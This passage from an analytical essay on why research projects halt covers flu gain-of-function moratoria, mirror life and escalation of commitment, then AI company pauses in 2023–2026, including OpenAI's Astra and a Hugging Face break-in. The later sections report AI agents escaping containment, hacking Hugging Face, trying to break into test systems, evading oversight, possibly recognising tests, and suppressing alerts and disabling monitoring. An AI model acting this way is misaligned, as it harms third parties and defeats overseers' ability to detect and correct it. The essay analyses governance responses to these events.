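The researchers ended their moratorium in January 2013, saying it had served its purpose in countries with rules for the work. The US government imposed the next halt. In the summer of 2014, staff at federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax, accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals, with exceptions for urgent public-health work. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review panel for such projects. By early 2019 the government had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

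These halts were much longer than the one in 1974 but achieved less of what the critics had wanted. They delayed further experiments without removing the original result, and the board was left arguing about how much to publish. NIH could have reviewed the experiments before paying for them, when little would have been lost by refusing. The accidents of 2014 changed policy in a way that two years of argument had not, although they were unrelated to Fouchier's or Kawaoka's experiments.

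### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes partly by their shape. Few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread widely. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed the risks were not so serious.

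"Confronting risks of mirror life" estimated that creating a mirror organism would probably take at least a decade. Some of its authors had hoped to make one themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who dropped the work after considering the dangers. Stopping meant giving up a research plan, but nobody had a product or a finished organism to defend.

Support for the warning spread during 2025. Scientists discussed it at Asilomar in February, at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the DNA conference, and many endorsed a statement against creating mirror life. Participants at later meetings in Paris and Manchester tried to settle which research should stop. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

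Deciding how early to stop is hard. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and they could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell, would make such drugs easier to produce but would also be a step towards a living mirror cell. The chemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has worked towards a mirror ribosome, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping research on mirror molecules. AI developers would face a similar dispute if they tried to ban a dangerous model while allowing the research that leads to it.

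So far, very few people have had to give up much to follow the call not to build mirror cells, so it is too early to say that the call has worked. A better test will come when someone is a year away from building one and believes it would be safe.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a general explanation of why halts come too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, industries, jobs and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

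Mirror life research is at an early stage, when researchers would lose little by stopping. But the evidence of danger is theoretical, so a sceptic like Zhu can reasonably ask for more. The H5N1 researchers were further along. They had proved that the virus could spread between mammals and already had it in their freezers. Berg's group acted between these two stages, when the method worked but hardly anybody made money from it, which may be the easiest time to get a halt.

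The theory fits the Manhattan Project less well. No customers or industries depended on the bomb in late 1944, and the reason for building it had weakened. The project continued because the people with authority wanted a bomb for other purposes and the people with doubts had no way to reach anyone else.

People who want to stop before the next strong result rely on Collingridge's point that control is easiest early, while OpenAI's case for iterative deployment relies on his point that nobody can foresee the harms without experience. Collingridge himself advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. That advice would favour keeping a model on the company's servers over publishing its weights, and would count against making the company's research depend on a model it might need to switch off.

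### Escalation of commitment

While Collingridge wrote about whole societies, the psychologist Barry Staw studied why individual decision-makers put more money into a project that is going badly. He called this escalation of commitment. According to Chatman and Flynn's *Full-Cycle Micro-Organizational Behavior Research* (2005), he got the idea from watching American presidents send more troops to Vietnam as the war got worse, and from his father, who spent nearly all his savings on a failing chain of shops.

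In 1976 Staw tested the idea on 240 business students. Each played an executive at a struggling company with a consumer products division and an industrial products division. Half of the students chose which division would get $10 million for research and development. The other half were told that a previous executive had chosen. Staw then told all the students that five years had passed and that the chosen division had done well or badly, an outcome he assigned at random. The students now had $20 million to split between the divisions.

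In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen a division to fund later gave it an average of 64.8% of new money (about $13 million) if it had done badly and 46.0% ($9.2 million) if it had done well. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports these figures and a weaker effect among students who had not made the first choice themselves. Staw's explanation was that people who feel responsible for a bad decision want to prove that it was right.

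The experiment has not held up well. When other researchers repeated its most important condition, the 96 participants put only 46% of the money back into the failing division. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons involving advertising and product design. They pointed out that Staw's students didn't have enough information to know which division was the better investment, so putting more money into the weaker one wasn't clearly a mistake. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no effect among 365 people, but *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

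Evidence from real projects is stronger in some ways because the stakes are higher, but it is harder to interpret. The Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York State cost more than $5 billion, and its owners abandoned it before it began normal operation. Staw and a colleague found that professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players who had cost them more, even after accounting for the players' performance.

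Staw's finding doesn't apply directly to a strong result, because a strong result is a success, and people in his experiment put less money into a division that had done well. A company that spends more after a strong result may simply expect a good return. Research on the effects of earlier successes is also mixed, according to Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026). Success can make managers overconfident and so more likely to persist with later failures, or secure enough to let a failing project go.

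Escalation is more relevant to the expensive period before a result. On 3 March 1945 James Byrnes, the head of the US Office of War Mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that the Manhattan Project's costs were approaching $2 billion with no assurance that it would produce a bomb. Byrnes wrote that if it failed, investigators and critics would be relentless. He suggested an outside review, but the fear of such criticism also gave officials a reason to finish the bomb to justify the spending.

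Escalation of commitment may also occur after a strong result if a safety test goes badly. The model is still a commercial success, but the leaders who approved it must now consider whether that was a mistake. This puts them closer to the position of Staw's students with a failing division. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested a project that was succeeding commercially and failing on safety.

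AI companies may also ask AI agents whether to continue. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave a version of Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. When the model's own first choice went badly, it put only $4.65 million of the $20 million back in, slightly less than when it had inherited the choice. But when two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. In another test, the model was told to play an executive who had championed a failing division for 20 years and whose job and savings depended on it, and it gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

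Newer models may behave differently, but a company that asks a team of agents to judge a project they have worked on shouldn't assume that the agents will be more detached than its staff.

Staw and colleagues later found that escalation at banks seemed to lessen after senior managers left. The banks became more willing to give up on bad loans, presumably because the new managers had no earlier decision to defend. An AI company could get some of this benefit by letting someone who didn't approve a project decide whether to halt it. At OpenAI, the chief executive normally makes both decisions.

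## Have AI companies halted their own projects, and what made them do it?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to stop some of their work for weeks at a time, though neither stopped building stronger models. OpenAI's board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to its mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not to investors. They had the formal power to shut the business down. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave staff and the public almost no details.

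Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Altman returned under a deal that replaced most of the board.

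OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman in 2023, but they could not stop the staff from continuing the project elsewhere. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's technology, the same research would have continued under an owner with no nonprofit board. A board that wanted to halt dangerous research would face the same problem unless much of the staff agreed with it. Showing the staff evidence of a specific danger might persuade more of them, but the 2023 board never did so.

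Some people believe that a research breakthrough prompted the dismissal. On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before it about a discovery they feared could threaten humanity. Reuters linked the letter to a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted a source who said that the board never received one and that research progress played no part in the dismissal.

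The later evidence suggests that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so this isn't conclusive. But Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for other directors about Altman's honesty, and Helen Toner, another director at the time, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI did have a strong result in 2023, when Pachocki's team became confident about reasoning models, but there is no good evidence that the board acted because of it. If Toner is right about ChatGPT, the directors might not have heard about a dangerous result in time to act.

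### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level required. The company said it would pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could build the safeguards, and would wait until the safeguards caught up.

Anthropic withdrew this pledge in February 2026. In version 3.0, it promised a delay only if its leaders thought that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The old rule applied whether or not Anthropic was ahead, and it required the company to show that its safeguards were adequate, whereas the new one requires somebody to show that the danger is significant.

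Anthropic's main reason was competition. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the new policy as warning that one developer pausing while others continued without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe".

The evidence about risk was also inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models added little to the risk of biological weapons. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could spend years unable to show either, and if it paused during that time, outsiders might conclude that it was raising a false alarm. Anthropic also expected models within about two years that, under the old policy, would probably have needed protection against state-backed hackers. It saw no realistic way to build that protection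 in time without slowing down drastically.

Critics replied that a pledge to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing becomes hard. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that without clear thresholds, the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm. The critics could add that competition was not new in 2026, since Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge and had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

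The critics seem right that the pledge could not bind Anthropic against its will, but it did strengthen the company's safeguards. To meet the standard for stronger protections, departments across the company had to work together on filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and those filters would probably have been weaker without the pledge. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it ever led to a pause.

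### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI had a written requirement to halt, and in August 2026 Astra nearly triggered it. The company had already stopped some work because of the Hugging Face break-in.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using online tools, then begins a two-week pause in reinforcement learning |
| 7 August | Announces that Astra may be Critical, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security rules |
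| 18 August | Says that the two-week pause has happened, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Rates Astra as Critical, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Begins releasing Astra |

OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of why it stopped. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) similarly reports that the company was tightening its standards more broadly as models improved. Two weeks later, a spokesperson explained Astra's late release by saying that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).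 OpenAI's September post also dated the two-week pause from the Hugging Face incident. The later account is more convincing because it matches the order of events. The incident caused the broadest pause, and the finding about Astra added restrictions on one model and on other cyber research.

Even the broadest pause covered only reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Other research and work on customer products continued, and OpenAI announced no pause in pretraining. It later resumed smaller training runs under stricter controls, using them to test its safeguards before restarting the large run. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first and capability research last. Forlini writes that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety concerns.

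OpenAI went furthest when it deactivated an unreleased model that it has never named. Both that model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI kept selling, had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Deactivating the unreleased model was presumably easier, since no customer had ever used it.

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the jobs it considered riskiest. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. From 7 August it also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so OpenAI could stop a dangerous run in about an hour. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it about a week after it happened.

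Monitoring takes substantial extra computing. If it adds 20%, a job that keeps 1,000 chips busy running a model needs about 200 more. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of its size. The delay to research probably cost more, though OpenAI didn't give a figure.

OpenAI justified resuming partly with a new test. It took the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack and added tempting chances to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the tests were simulations, and Astra may have recognised them as such.

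Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that OpenAI called the decline serious. OpenAI released the model, which otherwise seemed better behaved than its predecessor.

OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were already in place, so the restart may have been justified. But OpenAI set those requirements itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it restarted because it had met them or whether it chose requirements that it could meet by the end of August.

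OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra only to businesses and promised ordinary paying customers access within days (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The first release came only 27 days after the public finding. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced new or updated models in the same week. The timing may be a coincidence, but a longer halt would have left OpenAI's customers comparing its older model with newer ones from three competitors.

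Toner, by then a former director, called the pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports her view that pacing means taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable safety standard. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

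While OpenAI was slowing down in August, Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Its position changed over the autumn. In September Amodei called for pacing, and on 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

The threshold applies if Anthropic observes a dramatic speed-up or expects one. The company said it had relied on its expectations and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". That is sensible, because a company that waits for proof of acceleration will have less time to respond. But Anthropic had given up its old pledge, so meeting the threshold did not automatically stop any training.

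On 30 November Amodei announced three measures:

- Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January.
- It would release no new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers this a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

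Amodei said that no security incident caused the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. He didn't publish criteria for satisfactory progress. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants to resume and decides for itself whether it can.

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. One day's price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other news, but the rise doesn't support the idea that a company's share price will immediately fall if it slows down.

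Some people doubted that the delay was real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a model and be moving its computing to the next stage anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an insider would probably expose it. The loss curve Anthropic published on 4 December included an unreleased model from November, which fits the first commenter's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Records of how Anthropic used its chips before and after the decision would help show whether the delay was real, but Anthropic had dropped METR's planned check of its computing.

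### How much time these steps gain

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic stopped only one training run and continued its research. Staff and existing models can keep improving training methods during the six weeks, so the January run should start with better methods than a November run would have.

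Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He assumes that the company waits with each new model for as long as AI is taking over AI research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

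A separate analysis estimates the gain at about 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. The gain can be more than twice as long as the wait because the company would have to wait again with each new model.

Ranking these estimates against each other would be misleading because they measure different things. The figure of two or three days is for a single delay, while the estimates for waiting periods assume that a company follows a rule for years. The estimates also measure delays to different milestones. A waiting period delays the automation of white-collar work more than it delays the automation of AI research, probably because white-collar automation comes later, after more generations of models, each with its own wait.

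A company can continue its research during a waiting period by using its previous model. Suppose it does research twice as fast with that model as it would without AI, and three times as fast with the new one. In a 14-day wait, it does 28 days' worth of unaided research instead of 42. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 14 days' worth in a little under five days. Six such waits would therefore delay the company by about 28 days, compared with the 84 days in Häggström's calculation, which adds up the waits. If the previous model were nearly as good as the new one, the delay would be even shorter.

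*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter wait than Anthropic's, which restricts only capability research and lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier. Under the proposal, a developer would send an auditor a hash of the model's weights and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. annawang would allow this because a ban on further training might lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and because better methods would accumulate during the delay and allow a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards.

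None of these estimates measures safety directly. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal by January, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous AI by only two days. The 14 days also give testers far more time than the 24 hours Anthropic allowed before staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. But if the company uses the time mainly to prepare a bigger training run, even a long delay would do little good.

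The effect of the hold on general releases is hard to express in days. The hold may reduce misuse, but Anthropic can still use the withheld models internally, so the gap between its internal and public models will grow. If the hold lasts, it will be the most expensive of the three measures, because the company gives up revenue from new models.

### Pressure from staff, courts and regulators

The Pacing the Frontier letter appeared in late July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed it within about a week. They asked the US government for pacing tools and did not ask their own employers to stop. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes a response from someone who found the aims of such a slowdown a little vague and listed more concrete ones, such as better interpretability and independent auditors with plenty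 of practice. Lifland and colleagues argued that the government could already order companies to slow down with very little preparation, though preparing would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

The letter probably had more influence inside the companies than in Washington, because skilled employees can leave. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment. Freedman thought more researchers would have left without the pause. Pachocki also repeated the letter's language when he announced the new safeguards, calling for tools to coordinate pacing between companies and countries. The threat of leaving, which staff had used to bring Altman back in 2023, may have helped those who wanted OpenAI to slow down in 2026.

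On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the suit also alleges agents escaped containment more than 80 times. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

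Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers unlawful. His complaint relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and its title page doesn't mention SB 53. SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe their internal testing, but a broad court order could restrict that testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

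Boone also reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including one from October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable its monitoring. A company that publishes its failures may therefore give prosecutors evidence, but outsiders need that information to judge whether the company should stop. Courts could reduce this problem by giving lighter penalties to companies that disclose failures promptly.

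The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer over possible violations of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) describes the agency's demands for documents about incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The White House has so far relied more on cooperation. An official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra, and Amodei notes that a White House accord encourages companies to let in independent evaluators.

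By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. The companies may argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the incidents.

These cases came too late to cause OpenAI's summer halt. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and by then Astra had been on sale for more than two months. The cases could have influenced Anthropic's decisions in November, when a rival was in court and the FTC was asking Anthropic's executives to testify, but Amodei didn't give them as a reason.

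### What best explains each decision

| Decision | Most likely cause | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, then loses | Directors lose trust in Altman; staff and Microsoft force his return | OpenAI published only a summary of the review |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Competition | Anthropic also had doubts about rigid rules |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI first played down the link |
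| OpenAI restricts work on Astra | The written threshold | The incident had just shown how a model could escape |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Its leaders' forecast of faster progress | The gap between training runs may have been convenient |
| Anthropic holds back public releases | Weak filters against misuse | Fear of government intervention may have contributed |

A serious incident is the clearest trigger for a pause, but it isn't enough on its own. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, but the company did not pause in August. Its incidents looked less alarming because testers had accidentally given the models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment. OpenAI also had a written threshold for cyberattack capability, which Anthropic's scaling policy lacked. The two companies could therefore reach different decisions on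 similar evidence without breaking their own rules.

Written thresholds seem to work better for raising the alarm than for halting development. Within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI had told the public and tightened its security. Without a threshold, it might have argued about the test results for weeks. But OpenAI still restarted its largest run just before it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's threshold gave the company a reason to announce that research was speeding up, but its leaders still had to decide how to respond.

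Publicity probably mattered more for what happened after the halts began. OpenAI had good reason to stop unsafe workloads whether or not anybody outside knew about the attack. But Hugging Face had told OpenAI about the break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Once the story was out, OpenAI's staff, rivals and regulators were watching how it resumed. It published three posts on its safeguards in under four weeks and gave a date for restarting the large run. It would have had little reason to do either if the pause had been secret.

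Competition explains the length of the halts better than their timing. Amodei called six weeks substantial because rivals are so close, and OpenAI's delay also lasted only weeks. But both companies slowed down alone despite the competition. OpenAI paused while Anthropic carried on, and customers still rushed to buy Astra in September. Anthropic then delayed its next model without a promise from OpenAI to do the same. Both delays, as announced, are shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading US companies, so neither company has yet shown that it would stop long enough to lose its place.
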